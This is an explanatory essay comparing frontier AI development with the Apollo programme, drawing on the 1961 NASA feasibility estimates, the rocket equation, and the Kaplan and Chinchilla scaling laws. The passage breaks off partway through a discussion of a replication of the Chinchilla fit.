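# Is Frontier AI Development Like Executing a Known Plan, as Apollo Was?

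## Where the Apollo comparison comes from and what it claims

The Apollo comparison is about how close AI is to matching human abilities and what kind of work remains. Some people think the companies building the strongest AI systems are roughly where NASA was in the early 1960s, in that they know in outline what to build and the remaining work is a great deal of expensive engineering. Others think the field is closer to rocketry before anyone had worked out the mathematics, when enthusiasts could make things fly but could not tell whether any of them would ever reach space. The disagreement matters mostly for predicting when AI might match human abilities. If the science is settled, the work can roughly follow a schedule, but if an idea is missing, the search for it could go on almost indefinitely.

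President John F. Kennedy set the Apollo goal on 25 May 1961, when he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. Only one American, Alan Shepard, had then flown in space, and his flight had lasted fifteen minutes. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, just over eight years after Kennedy's request. The physics was long settled, and NASA's planners in 1961 expected to need no major breakthrough.

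*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and also the work of building them. Most of these models grew out of large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous quantities of text by predicting what comes next. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, sometimes by a lot, and this explains part of the disagreement about when it will arrive. *Scaling* means improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with broadly the same methods.

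An *execution problem* is a goal for which the theory is in hand and each open problem has at least one known route to a solution. It can still be very hard, and it can fail. A *conceptual breakthrough* is a new idea that the goal requires and that more money or effort on existing methods would not supply. Someone who thinks scaling alone will produce AGI therefore thinks AGI is an especially simple execution problem. Someone who thinks scaling is not enough can still consider AGI an execution problem if they think the other missing pieces all have known routes to a solution.

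In forecasting, a *reference class* is the group of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new case to estimate its odds or duration. A *prior* is the probability the forecaster assigns before counting the detailed evidence about the case itself. If AGI belongs with Apollo and the atomic bomb, the prior gives a well-funded effort a good chance of succeeding within a decade or so. The prior is far lower if AGI belongs with space travel as people imagined it in 1800.

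### A rocket with an unknown distance to cover

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), used Apollo to show what AI lacks. He writes that every few decades since the 1940s, a new technique has raised hopes of general machine intelligence, but each time progress slowed and researchers found that they needed more ideas, without knowing how many or which. He cites Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, who predicted in 1970 that machines would reach it in three to eight years. Evans says these past errors don't show that today's optimists are wrong, only that people should hesitate.

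He then argues that the experts disagree because they have no theory to settle the matter. Researchers understand LLMs at a mechanical level, but they have no coherent account of what general intelligence is, why people have more of it than dogs, or why LLMs work as well as they do. He thinks surveying the experts doesn't help, because an average of many uncertain guesses is still a guess.

NASA's Apollo engineers had theories of gravity and rocket engineering. They could model the pressures in a combustion chamber and predict what would happen if they made a rocket 25% bigger, and they knew how far it had to go. Evans suggests that Isaac Newton, given the Saturn rocket's weight, thrust and fuel, could in principle have worked out whether it would reach the Moon. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for LLMs, he says, because nobody knows why the models work, how big they can get, or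 how far they still have to go.

Evans partly accepts the reply that AI is simply in its empirical stage, with observation preceding theory as Galileo preceded Newton. But he says that although observers can see the rocket going up, they still don't know where the Moon is, so they can't plot people and ChatGPT on one chart and extend a line from one to the other.

This argument involves two separate unknowns. We may not know what a larger model will be able to do, and we may not know what counts as AGI or how far off it is. A perfect law relating a model's size to its abilities would be of little use to a forecaster if nobody could agree which abilities amount to AGI. We could also agree on a test of AGI and still not know whether a larger model would pass it.

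Evans also leaves open whether the models will get there; his answer is "Maybe, yes!" If nobody can compute when they will arrive, a confident forecast of 2070 is as unjustified as a confident forecast of 2028. He does expect this wave of AI to end up as more software and more automation, but he presents that as the answer he prefers, and it does not follow from the Apollo analogy.

Evans notes a weakness in the analogy, which is that a failed Moon programme would not have threatened humanity, as some people fear AI might. His remark that engineers knew why rockets didn't explode somewhat overstates their knowledge, since the Saturn V's main engines destroyed themselves on the test stand before NASA's contractors found a fix. It is also unclear whether people need to know why a thing works in order to plan with it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century before anyone had a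 theory of heat engines, and their builders improved them by measurement. A reliable pattern in the data might give AI developers a basis for planning, as gravity did for Apollo, if it holds far enough beyond the cases already observed.

### Trees, ladders and aircraft

People were already comparing AI research to reaching the Moon while Apollo was under way. Hubert Dreyfus (1965) attacked the optimism of the field's founders in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early AI anthology, had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward flight to the Moon.

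The line has since been credited to both Dreyfus brothers. Hubert alone signed the 1965 paper, though he thanked his brother Stuart in it. In the Harvard Philosophy Department's *In Memoriam* (2017), Sean Kelly recalls that Hubert later credited the quip to Stuart, in a version with a monkey instead of a man. A third wording apparently comes from *Mind Over Machine*, the brothers' joint book of the 1980s, but the evidence here is a quotation in a mailing-list post, Speranza's *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus and Herbert Paul Grice*.

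The joke rests on a distinction that is still central to the debate. Dreyfus asked whether AI was like an object approaching the speed of light, where each further gain takes more effort, or like the man in the tree, who faces a gap that no amount of climbing will close. His opponents had in effect treated AI as an execution problem. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs was needed to give a computer the power to prove an important theorem and compose serious music within ten years. Simon had also predicted a computer chess champion by 1967. Dreyfus pointed out that the three men's chess program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation and had mostly learned how complicated language is. He noted that a few years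 earlier the Moon flight had been science fiction and a versatile print-reading machine had seemed imminent, whereas now the Moon project was well under way and there was still no sign of the print reader.

The AI researchers were not persuaded. In a 1968 reply, excerpted in The Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert of MIT complained of technical nonsense in every paragraph. John McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, answered more mildly that he had always thought AI was likely to be a difficult scientific problem, so not all the founders had believed they were carrying out a plan.

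Sixty years on, Dreyfus's record is mixed. He was wrong that digital computers could not cope with ordinary language, since LLMs running on them now translate and converse. He was also wrong about chess, where the search methods he thought had stalled beat the world champion in 1997, once engineers had made them fast enough. His criticism of hand-written language rules holds up better, because a different method succeeded where they had failed. But recognizing the limits of one method told him very little about how far away the next one was, or what machine it would run on.

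The brothers' later work also bears on Evans's argument. In *Communication breakdown*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1986) responded to Patrick Suppes, a pioneer of computer-aided teaching, who had claimed that a computer would need an explicit theory of talking before it could talk. They replied that no such theory existed and, if they were right about human intelligence, none ever would. Nobody has written one since, but computers can now talk. So a result can be achieved without a theory, though nobody can then say beforehand when it will come.

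Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, offered a more elaborate version around 2020 in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He compares AI research since 1956 to putting people up in balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks, the method behind LLMs) to an engine light enough for powered flight. He expects such aircraft to change the world, but he places human-level intelligence on the Moon, which no improved aircraft will reach because rockets work on different principles.

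Brooks adds that the size of the planet matters. At a fixed density, a planet's surface gravity is proportional to its radius, so an Earth of twice the diameter would have twice the surface gravity, and today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit from it. With four times the diameter, chemical rockets might never be enough. Brooks says AI researchers do not know which planet they are on. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have made a convincing case for or against chemical rockets reaching the Moon.

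Brooks says he held his beliefs before he found an analogy to fit them, so the essay is better read as a clear statement of a view than as evidence for it. The analogy assumes that deep learning is an aircraft, which is the point in dispute. A commenter on the essay objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while between present AI and human-level AI there are many useful systems, each of which may teach researchers something about minds. A forum post, *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, has a similar exchange. The fallacy is to call climbing Everest a good start on a trip to the Moon. The opposite mistake, also named there, is to attack the real problem directly and get nowhere when work on neighbouring problems would have revealed its parts.

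Others have used Apollo to argue for optimism. In one online forum debate, a participant claimed that an Apollo-sized project could produce AGI in around a decade, using as a yardstick a 14-year programme that cost about $170 billion in 2005 dollars. The same person's own estimate ranged from 5 to 20 years and from $1 billion to $100 billion. This argument uses Apollo as a reference class and takes the duration more or less directly from it. Another participant objected that most people working on AGI had no idea how large the gap was between what they knew and what they would need to know. If that is true, a budget based on Apollo is not very informative, because NASA drew up its budget for a gap it had measured.

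### Two other uses of Apollo

Apollo also appears in AI debates as a model of how to run and pay for a large public effort. In November 2024 a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. In response, Chessen and Martell (2025) argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that Apollo was the better template. By their figures, each project cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today, but Apollo was civilian and public, and it spread skills and technology across the country. They want a similar programme that would fund education, energy supply, safety research and civilian applications.

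None of this requires building AGI to be a matter of executing a known plan. Chessen and Martell want the government to fund alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in case another approach works better, which is a sensible hedge for a planner who is unsure of the route. In *Hey Google, What's a Moonshot?*, an article about Silicon Valley's fondness for the word, the historian Thomas Haigh describes Apollo as "a widely misunderstood model for spectacular innovation". People easily slide from "we should fund this like Apollo" to "this will work like Apollo", which is a fair example of that misunderstanding.

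Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years about the dangers of advanced AI, uses rocketry for a different purpose, to convey how little anyone understands about making such systems safe. He asks whether people could steer the rocket, and the answer could differ from whether it will fly. Building AGI might be an execution problem while the basic theory for making it safe is still missing.

### When a project is the execution of a known plan

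To test the comparison, we need to say what kind of project Apollo was. Joseph Martin and Marta Halina come close to an answer in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019). They argue that the atomic bomb project paid off because physicists had already worked out the principles, the goal was sharply defined, and the government concentrated experts and money on it under the pressure of war. After the first test explosion, everyone involved knew that they had succeeded. AI researchers, they wrote, lacked the principles and did not even agree on how they would recognise AGI, so a crash programme would be a much riskier investment.

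Put together with Evans's argument, this gives four conditions for calling a project the execution of a known plan:

1. A theory predicts results from resources, so that engineers can say beforehand roughly what a larger machine will do.
2. The target is fixed and lies at a known distance.
3. Each open problem has at least one known route to a solution, even if nobody has yet followed it to the end.
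4. Money and organisation are the main limits on progress.

The pressure of war is left off the list because it explains why a government pays but has little bearing on whether the spending will work. The condition about money depends heavily on the others. Without a route to the goal, a bigger budget only funds more approaches that can't reach it. Martin and Halina thought in 2019 that no AI project was anywhere near the Manhattan Project's cost, which they put at about $30 billion in modern money. That part of their case is now much weaker, since by 2025 Chessen and Martell wrote that training a single model might cost $100 billion by 2027. Plentiful money shows only that investors believe the other conditions hold, or are willing to bet that they do.

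Each condition is a matter of degree, and AI could meet one and fail another. The historical projects did not meet them all perfectly either. The bomb's designers found that the simple design that suited uranium would not work with plutonium, so they had to devise another way to detonate a plutonium bomb. The next section examines how far Apollo met the four conditions in 1961, and later sections examine how far frontier AI meets them.

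## What NASA knew and did not know in 1961

When Kennedy addressed Congress in May 1961, the United States had hardly any experience of flying people in space, but it could draw on nearly sixty years of rocket theory and practice, some of it from Russia and Germany. In the months around the decision, several groups of engineers and scientists wrote assessments of what could be done with this knowledge. They mostly agreed that a Moon landing was possible, but disagreed a great deal about its date, cost and method.

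### The work already done

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903. It gives a rocket's change in speed from its exhaust speed and the ratio of its full to its empty mass, so anyone who could estimate those quantities could work out whether a design would leave the Earth. Tsiolkovsky also proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, 65 years before a rocket with a hydrogen stage carried astronauts. In March 1926 the American physicist Robert Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose about 12 metres. In October 1942 a V-2, the missile that Wernher von Braun's team was developing for the German army, climbed past 80 kilometres. Von Braun and many of his engineers moved to the United States after the war, and by 1961 he was running the NASA centre that developed large rockets.

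The physics of a Moon flight was nearly as well settled in 1903 as in 1961, but nobody in 1903 could have drawn up a schedule for one, because there was no suitable engine, guidance system or heat shield and no way to estimate how long each would take to develop. Rocketry had a theory that predicts results, the first of the four conditions for a known plan, decades before it came close to meeting the other three.

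Two projects had narrowed the gap by 1961. Von Braun's team had been working since 1958 on the Saturn, which clustered eight smaller engines to produce 1.5 million pounds of thrust. NASA was also paying for the F-1, a single engine meant to produce that much thrust by itself. Existing American engines produced about 180,000 pounds. The Eisenhower administration had started both projects but had not approved a trip to the Moon.

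The goal of a Moon landing also predated Kennedy's speech. According to NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959), the committee's members could not agree that May whether to aim for a landing or only for a flight around the Moon. George Low, then in charge of human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, wanted the landing, partly because he thought it would be "easier to sell". The space historian John Logsdon writes in *Project Apollo* that Low lobbied the others and won them over by June. NASA's long-range plan that December put the landing some time "beyond 1970". Kennedy therefore moved up and funded a landing that NASA had already tentatively planned.

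### A plan without a breakthrough

Low formed a small working group in October 1960, and on 7 February 1961 NASA's management received its report, *A Plan for Manned Lunar Landing*. The group wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" for people to fly safely to the Moon. It expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, at an average cost of about $700 million a year for ten years, or $7 billion in all. (The date range in Courtney Brooks, James Grimwood and Loyd Swenson (1979), in *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history, is 1968 to 1970.)

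The claim is narrower than it sounds when people quote it alone. In the sentence before it, Low's group warned that it would be misleading to suggest that anyone could clearly foresee all the major problems. The group expected research to supply the basic information for a landing project within three to five years, so NASA did not yet have it in early 1961. The group claimed that ordinary research, most of which NASA had already scheduled, would be enough.

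The group also denied that it was proposing a "crash" programme. At each stage NASA would commit as little money as it could until it had the background information for the next stage. The parts of the plan were fairly independent, and NASA could decide as late as 1965 to build a space station first. By then, its only spending on the lunar craft would have been for designs.

For example, it considered two ways to reach the Moon. One was to launch six or seven Saturn C-2s, a planned version of the Saturn with a hydrogen-burning second stage, and use most of them to refuel a craft in Earth orbit. The other was to build a much larger rocket called Nova and fly directly. Low's group thought a Nova with four F-1 engines might manage the trip in one launch and one with eight almost certainly would. NASA would speed up Nova's development if refuelling in orbit proved too cumbersome, and could delay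 it if refuelling proved easy.

Low was an advocate, and NASA wanted the report for its budget presentations to Congress. His group had not examined how many staff the plan would need, though it acknowledged that the two main NASA centres involved had too few people to support it. The group was also far too optimistic about money. Its technical judgement deserves more weight, mostly because reviewers with no stake in the programme, and some who disliked it, also treated a landing as eventually achievable.

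### The gap in tonnes

A craft bound for the Moon has to leave Earth orbit at close to escape speed, about 11 kilometres a second, so the planners could express much of their problem as a single quantity, the weight a rocket could send off at that speed. Low's group expected the best American rocket of 1961 to send 750 pounds (340 kilograms). According to *Chariots for Apollo*, a landing required 27 to 36 tonnes, roughly 80 to 107 times as much.

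NASA had already scheduled part of the increase. Low's group expected the figure to reach 1.1 tonnes in 1963, double with the first Saturn in 1964, and pass 7 tonnes when the C-2 entered service in 1967. A single C-2, at 7 to 8 tonnes, could carry people around the Moon, but landing them and bringing them back would take three to five times that capacity.

In June 1961, a committee led by Bruce Lundin of NASA's Lewis Research Center showed where such figures came from. It worked backwards from a spacecraft of 5.7 tonnes arriving back near the Earth. To send that home, a craft of about 13 tonnes would have to take off from the Moon, so about 14 tonnes would have to land there. That required 33 tonnes to leave the Earth's neighbourhood, and launching those 33 tonnes from Earth orbit required 95 tonnes in orbit. The committee calculated each step with the rocket equation, using an assumed exhaust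 speed and the change in speed needed for that part of the trip. Dividing the 95 tonnes by what each rocket could lift to orbit gave five C-2s, or two of a proposed larger Saturn called the C-3.

Four months earlier, Low's group had wanted six or seven C-2s for a lighter spacecraft. The estimates probably differed because Low's group assumed less energetic, storable propellants for the trip home, while Lundin's committee assumed hydrogen. A third NASA group, under William Fleming, considered a direct flight. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, it concluded that the stage for the final approach and landing would alone weigh 43 tonnes, more than the whole load in the 27-to-36-tonne estimate. The size of the gap therefore depended on choices that nobody had yet made, although each set of choices gave a definite number.

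The same arithmetic helped select the goal. On 20 April 1961, eight days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson whether there was any space contest the United States could win. Von Braun replied to Johnson on 29 April, giving his own views rather than NASA's. He wrote that the Soviet Union had a rocket that could put 14,000 pounds (6.4 tonnes) into orbit, enough to launch a small laboratory immediately and just about enough to send one man around the Moon. But it could land only about 1,400 pounds on the Moon, too little to include a rocket for a man's return.

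Von Braun wrote that the United States had no good chance of beating the Soviets to a laboratory in space, a "sporting chance" of beating them around the Moon, and "an excellent chance" of beating them to a landing. Landing someone and bringing him home would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the Soviets' existing ones, and he thought it unlikely that they had one. He recommended the landing, the hardest of the three, because the Soviet lead mattered least there.

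His factor of ten was too low. The 95 tonnes in Lundin's calculation is about fifteen times what the Soviet rocket could lift into orbit, and the Saturn V that eventually flew could lift about twenty times as much as the Soviet rocket. But the error did not weaken the argument, since a larger factor only made the existing Soviet rocket less useful.

In practice, the second condition, a fixed target at a known distance, meant being able to rank goals in this way. The planners knew the distance to the Moon precisely, but the useful measure was the weight of the rocket, which they knew to within a factor of about two.

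### Dates from 1966 to 1975

Estimates from outside the group around Low were gloomier. Six scientists under the chemist Donald Hornig told Eisenhower in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960) that a landing could come only in about 1975. They estimated that it would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of about $8 billion for sending people around the Moon. They said no booster then planned was capable of a landing mission, and named three possible routes: an all-chemical Nova, a Nova with a nuclear upper stage, and rendezvous in Earth orbit.

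The panel used the rule of thumb that a rocket programme's cost is proportional to the empty weight of the rocket and its payload. Nova would weigh about six times as much as Saturn, so the panel multiplied Saturn's costs by six, and by four for a lower estimate, since some engineering would carry over. It then assumed that Nova would follow Saturn by seven years, reaching in 1968 the stage Saturn had reached in 1961, which gave the date of 1975. That date reflected a judgement about how fast the country would choose to proceed, and the panel called its projections beyond 1970 crude.

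The Wiesner Committee's *Report to the President-Elect of the Ad Hoc Committee on Space* (1961) reached Kennedy ten days before he took office. Jerome Wiesner of MIT, soon to be his science adviser, chaired the committee. Its members agreed that a Moon landing was impossible with any vehicle under development. They thought Saturn was so complex that it might never work reliably, and they considered it the "maximum elaboration of present technology", with no route to anything further. They worried that the jump to the F-1, with more than eight times the thrust of existing engines, might be too large, and suggested developing a smaller engine alongside it. Above all, they asked for entirely new ideas that might lead to "real breakthroughs", such as Orion, a proposal to propel a spacecraft with a series of small nuclear bombs.

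The committee's experts objected to Saturn much as Dreyfus would later object to AI programs, which he compared to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. They were partly right, since the rocket that went to the Moon did need a new engine, the F-1. But the first version of Saturn, with its eight clustered engines, flew ten times between 1961 and 1965 without a failure. The Saturn V also used a cluster of engines, five F-1s, and Apollo did not need Orion. The committee had called its own review hasty, and its members seem to have underestimated how far existing methods could be extended. Their doubt about the F-1 was reasonable, though, and NASA had to work hard to dispel it, so this case does not show that sceptics of scaling are usually wrong.

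After Gagarin's flight, the official estimates of the landing date moved earlier and the estimated costs rose. *Chariots for Apollo* recounts that James Webb, the new head of NASA, told a congressional committee in April that Apollo would cost between $20 billion and $40 billion over ten years without a crash programme. His predecessor, Keith Glennan, had put it at $15 billion. On 22 April NASA gave Johnson 1967 as a possible date for the earliest landing attempt, and $33.7 billion as the cost of its entire programme through 1970. The entire programme would have cost $22.3 billion over the same period at the slower pace planned under Eisenhower, with a landing after 1970 but before 1975.

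Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, told Kennedy on 28 April that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could yet land people on the Moon, but that with a strong effort the United States "could conceivably be first" by 1966 or 1967. William Fleming (1961), in *A Feasible Approach for an Early Manned Lunar Landing*, then laid out a programme, which he described as a first cut, for a first attempt in 1967. His group concluded that this date was "not unreasonable" given a truly determined national effort.

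| Estimate | Made in | First landing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee panel | December 1960 | About 1975 | $26–38 billion, after about $8 billion for flights around the Moon |
| Low's group at NASA | February 1961 | 1968–1971 | About $7 billion over ten years |
| Webb | April 1961 | – | $20–40 billion over ten years |
| NASA's reply to Johnson | April 1961 | 1967 at the earliest | $33.7 billion for the whole space programme through 1970 |
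| Johnson | April 1961 | 1966 or 1967 | About $1 billion a year more than existing plans |
| Von Braun | April 1961 | 1967 or 1968 | Well over $1 billion extra in the first year, perhaps twice that or more later |
| Fleming | June 1961 | 1967 | – |
| What happened | | July 1969 | About $25 billion |

The costs in the table cover different things, so they can be compared only roughly. Apollo cost about $25 billion by NASA's final accounting, which is in the lower part of Webb's range and more than three and a half times Low's figure. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference. Low's group assumed that NASA would continue work it was already paying for, such as the F-1, and may have left some of that cost out of its total. Even so, the group forecast the cost poorly, although it had the engineering broadly right.

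Apollo's spending peaked in 1966 at about $3 billion, a little under 0.4% of American GDP. NASA's whole budget that year was nearly twice that. Chessen and Martell's proposal for an AGI programme uses a figure of 0.4% a year, which fits Apollo's peak, but the average over all of Apollo was closer to 0.25%.

The landing came six years earlier than the sceptics had predicted and two years later than NASA's 1967 target. Kennedy's end-of-decade deadline gave the engineers more than two years beyond that target, and they used nearly all of it. Low's February range, estimated before Gagarin flew and for a plan with far less money, included the actual date.

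NASA could also estimate what speed would cost. It told Johnson that finishing several years sooner would add about $10 billion, largely because it would have to pay for the work in a shorter time. Robert Seamans, its general manager, had told Webb in March that more money would bring the landing forward from 1973 to 1970. These figures were rough, and the people who produced them wanted the money. But offering to trade money for time only makes sense if a lack of money is holding up the work, which is the fourth condition. The planners thought it largely was, although von Braun also complained about hiring limits and contracts that took eight to ten months to sign.

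### What was open when Kennedy spoke

In May 1961, NASA had still to settle:

- the method of getting to the Moon;
- the size and design of the launch rocket, and whether it would burn solid or liquid fuel;
- stable combustion in the F-1 engine;
- rendezvous, docking and refuelling in orbit;
- heating on re-entry at the speed of a return from the Moon;
- the nature of the lunar surface;
- protection against radiation in space;
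- the effects of long weightlessness on people.

Low's group had called the last two the most serious questions for the design of the spacecraft. At the time, no American had been weightless for more than about a minute. If people could not tolerate weightlessness for days, the spacecraft would need artificial gravity. If they needed heavy shielding, the weights in every calculation would rise. On 31 March 1961 the Space Science Board of the National Academy of Sciences wrote to Webb that nobody could yet decide whether people would be able to go on early expeditions to the Moon, but it still urged the government to plan on the premise that they would.

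The case that Apollo was a known plan is weakest here. No theory predicted how the human body would fare on a trip to the Moon, and an unfavourable answer could have changed the project considerably. But the planners had a sequence of tests, first with animals and then with people on longer and longer flights, and a fallback if the tests went badly. The fallback satisfies the third condition, a known route to a solution, though with less certainty than an equation would give.

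The question of how to get to the Moon stayed open longest. Lundin's committee compared several kinds of rendezvous, including one in lunar orbit, in which a small craft goes down to the surface and returns to a mother ship. The committee preferred assembly in Earth orbit, which it considered safer, while Fleming's group had chosen direct flight. NASA officials heard both reports on 10 June, and according to *Chariots for Apollo*, neither committee had made real progress. In October, engineers at NASA's Langley centre argued that rendezvous in lunar orbit would need only one advanced Saturn and could put people on the Moon in March 1966.

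In a memorandum of 20 November 1961, quoted by Logsdon, Wiesner complained that six months after the announcement none of the crucial hardware had progressed beyond the study phase. NASA accepted a launch rocket with five F-1 engines soon afterwards, but took almost another year to make its final choice of method. It chose rendezvous in lunar orbit, which Low's report had not considered.

In September 1962, at Rice University in Houston, Kennedy described a rocket more than 300 feet tall, made of new metal alloys, "some of which have not yet been invented". That seems to contradict Low's group, which had ruled out the need for any invention, but Kennedy was trying to win support for an expensive programme, and its difficulty was part of the appeal. Developing new alloys also did not require a conceptual breakthrough. Metallurgists knew how to look for them, more money would pay for more searching,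 and if an alloy turned out heavier than hoped, engineers could calculate how much payload the rocket would lose.

Most of what Low's group specified never flew. Logsdon notes that the C-2 did not get beyond preliminary design, and NASA never built Nova either. A single Saturn V replaced the six or seven rockets planned for each landing, and the two spacecraft it sent to the Moon on Apollo 11 weighed about 44 tonnes together, more than the top of the 1961 range. Having a known plan in 1961 meant knowing that at least one route existed. The planners could see more than one way to close a gap they had measured, using engines already in development, and they did not need to predict correctly which way NASA would choose.

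## What the rocket equation and AI scaling laws can predict

NASA's planners could measure their gap in tonnes because the rocket equation converts a change in speed into a mass. People who think AI is in a similar position usually point to *scaling laws*, fitted formulas that relate a model's error, or another score, to its size, data or computing power. Both the equation and these laws let people estimate what a larger machine will do before building it, but they give quite different kinds of estimates, as the following examples show.

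### Leaving Earth orbit

A rocket speeds up by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass M, with no outside force acting on it, ejects a small mass dm at speed v relative to itself. Total momentum has to stay the same, so the rocket gains as much momentum forwards, M × du, as the exhaust takes backwards, v × dm. Each small gain in speed therefore equals v multiplied by the fraction of its remaining mass that the rocket has just thrown away. Adding up these gains from the full mass down to the empty mass gives

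change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass)

where ln is the natural logarithm. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation*, a teaching page, goes through the same steps and then applies the result to a launch into an orbit 200 miles up. That takes about 25,000 feet per second (7.6 km/s). With an exhaust speed of about 3.4 km/s the full rocket has to weigh a little over nine times as much as the empty one, which NASA rounds to ten. Most of the remaining tenth is structure and engines, and the payload is about 1% of the weight at launch.

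Apollo's departure from Earth orbit is a simpler case because there is no air resistance. The Saturn V's third stage burned hydrogen, had an exhaust speed of about 4.1 km/s, and needed to add about 3.1 km/s to the spacecraft's speed. The ratio of starting mass to final mass is therefore e^(3.1/4.1), or 2.13. About 63 tonnes of spacecraft and empty stage remained at the end of the burn, so the mass at the start had to be 63 × 2.13, or about 134 tonnes.

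Apollo 11's flight was close to this prediction. The rocket weighed about 135 tonnes when it reached orbit, and some of its hydrogen boiled away before the engine restarted. The two spacecraft account for 44 of the 63 tonnes, and the rest was the empty stage, its ring of guidance equipment, the adapter around the lunar module and some leftover propellant. The burn took the rocket from about 7.8 to 10.8 km/s. The gain was 3.0 km/s rather than 3.1, mostly because the rocket was climbing against gravity, which the ideal equation ignores. NASA's *Saturn V Launch Vehicle Flight Evaluation Report* (1969) lists no failure or deviation that seriously affected the mission.

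The equation also lets us check the planners' figures from eight years earlier. Lundin's committee wanted 95 tonnes in orbit to send 33 tonnes towards the Moon. If it assumed a similar engine, about 45 tonnes (95 divided by 2.13) would remain after the burn. Subtracting the 33 tonnes leaves about 12 for empty stages. The third stage that flew weighed roughly 11 tonnes empty.

Because the formula is exact, planners can also calculate the effect of a shortfall in performance. If the engine's exhaust speed had come out 5% low, Apollo would have needed about 140 tonnes in orbit instead of 134. In Evans's example, if engineers make every part of a rocket 25% heavier, the change in speed stays the same and the payload grows by 25%.

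The exhaust speed in the rocket equation is a number engineers measure on a test stand, and they could not have used the equation to predict that vibrations might destroy the F-1 engine. The equation also doesn't give a cost or date. Its great advantage is that its answer is a speed, which can be compared directly with the speed needed to reach the Moon. Astronomers and mathematicians could work out that speed without knowing anything about the rocket.

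### Laws fitted to language models

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or a piece of one. Researchers score the model by its *loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%. The loss can't reach zero, because people's writing is never completely predictable.

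In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a small power of whichever of parameters, training data or computing power was in short supply. When a developer splits computing power well between a larger model and more training, loss is proportional to computing power raised to −0.05. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power. Doubling the parameters alone cuts the loss by about 5%.

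These returns are tiny, but they were steady over eight orders of magnitude in computing power. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that some constants have no fundamental meaning, since they depend on how the researchers split the text into tokens.

The paper also recommended that developers with ten times the computing power make their models 5.5 times larger and train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers did more or less that over the next two years, building models of 178 billion, 280 billion and 530 billion parameters and training each on roughly 300 billion tokens.

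Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. Kaplan's team had used the same number of training steps for every model, on a schedule suited to long runs, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Most of its models were also very small. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, matched the schedule to the length of each run, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They predicted that a model a quarter the size of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, would do better than Gopher if it were trained with the same computing power on about four times as much text.

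DeepMind tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 collections of text in a standard test set. The largest runs in one of the experiments behind the prediction had used less than a hundredth of Chinchilla's computing power, so the prediction held far beyond that experiment's data. But the previous law had also fitted its own data well, and for two years it had led developers to build models that were too big for the amount of text they trained on. The rocket equation, used correctly, could not have produced this kind of error, because it doesn't depend on which rockets someone has tested.

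Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited training data. The constants A and B scale these losses, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

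For Chinchilla, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and dividing 406.4 by that gives a size term of 0.083. 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the data term 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten reduces the size term to 0.038 and the data term to 0.086, for a predicted loss of 1.81.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the larger model needs about 6 × 10^25, a hundred times as many as the smaller one. Its loss is 6% lower, and the typical probability of the right token rises from about 14% to 16%.

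### How much the fits can bear

These constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original figures. The published formula fitted the reconstructed data badly.

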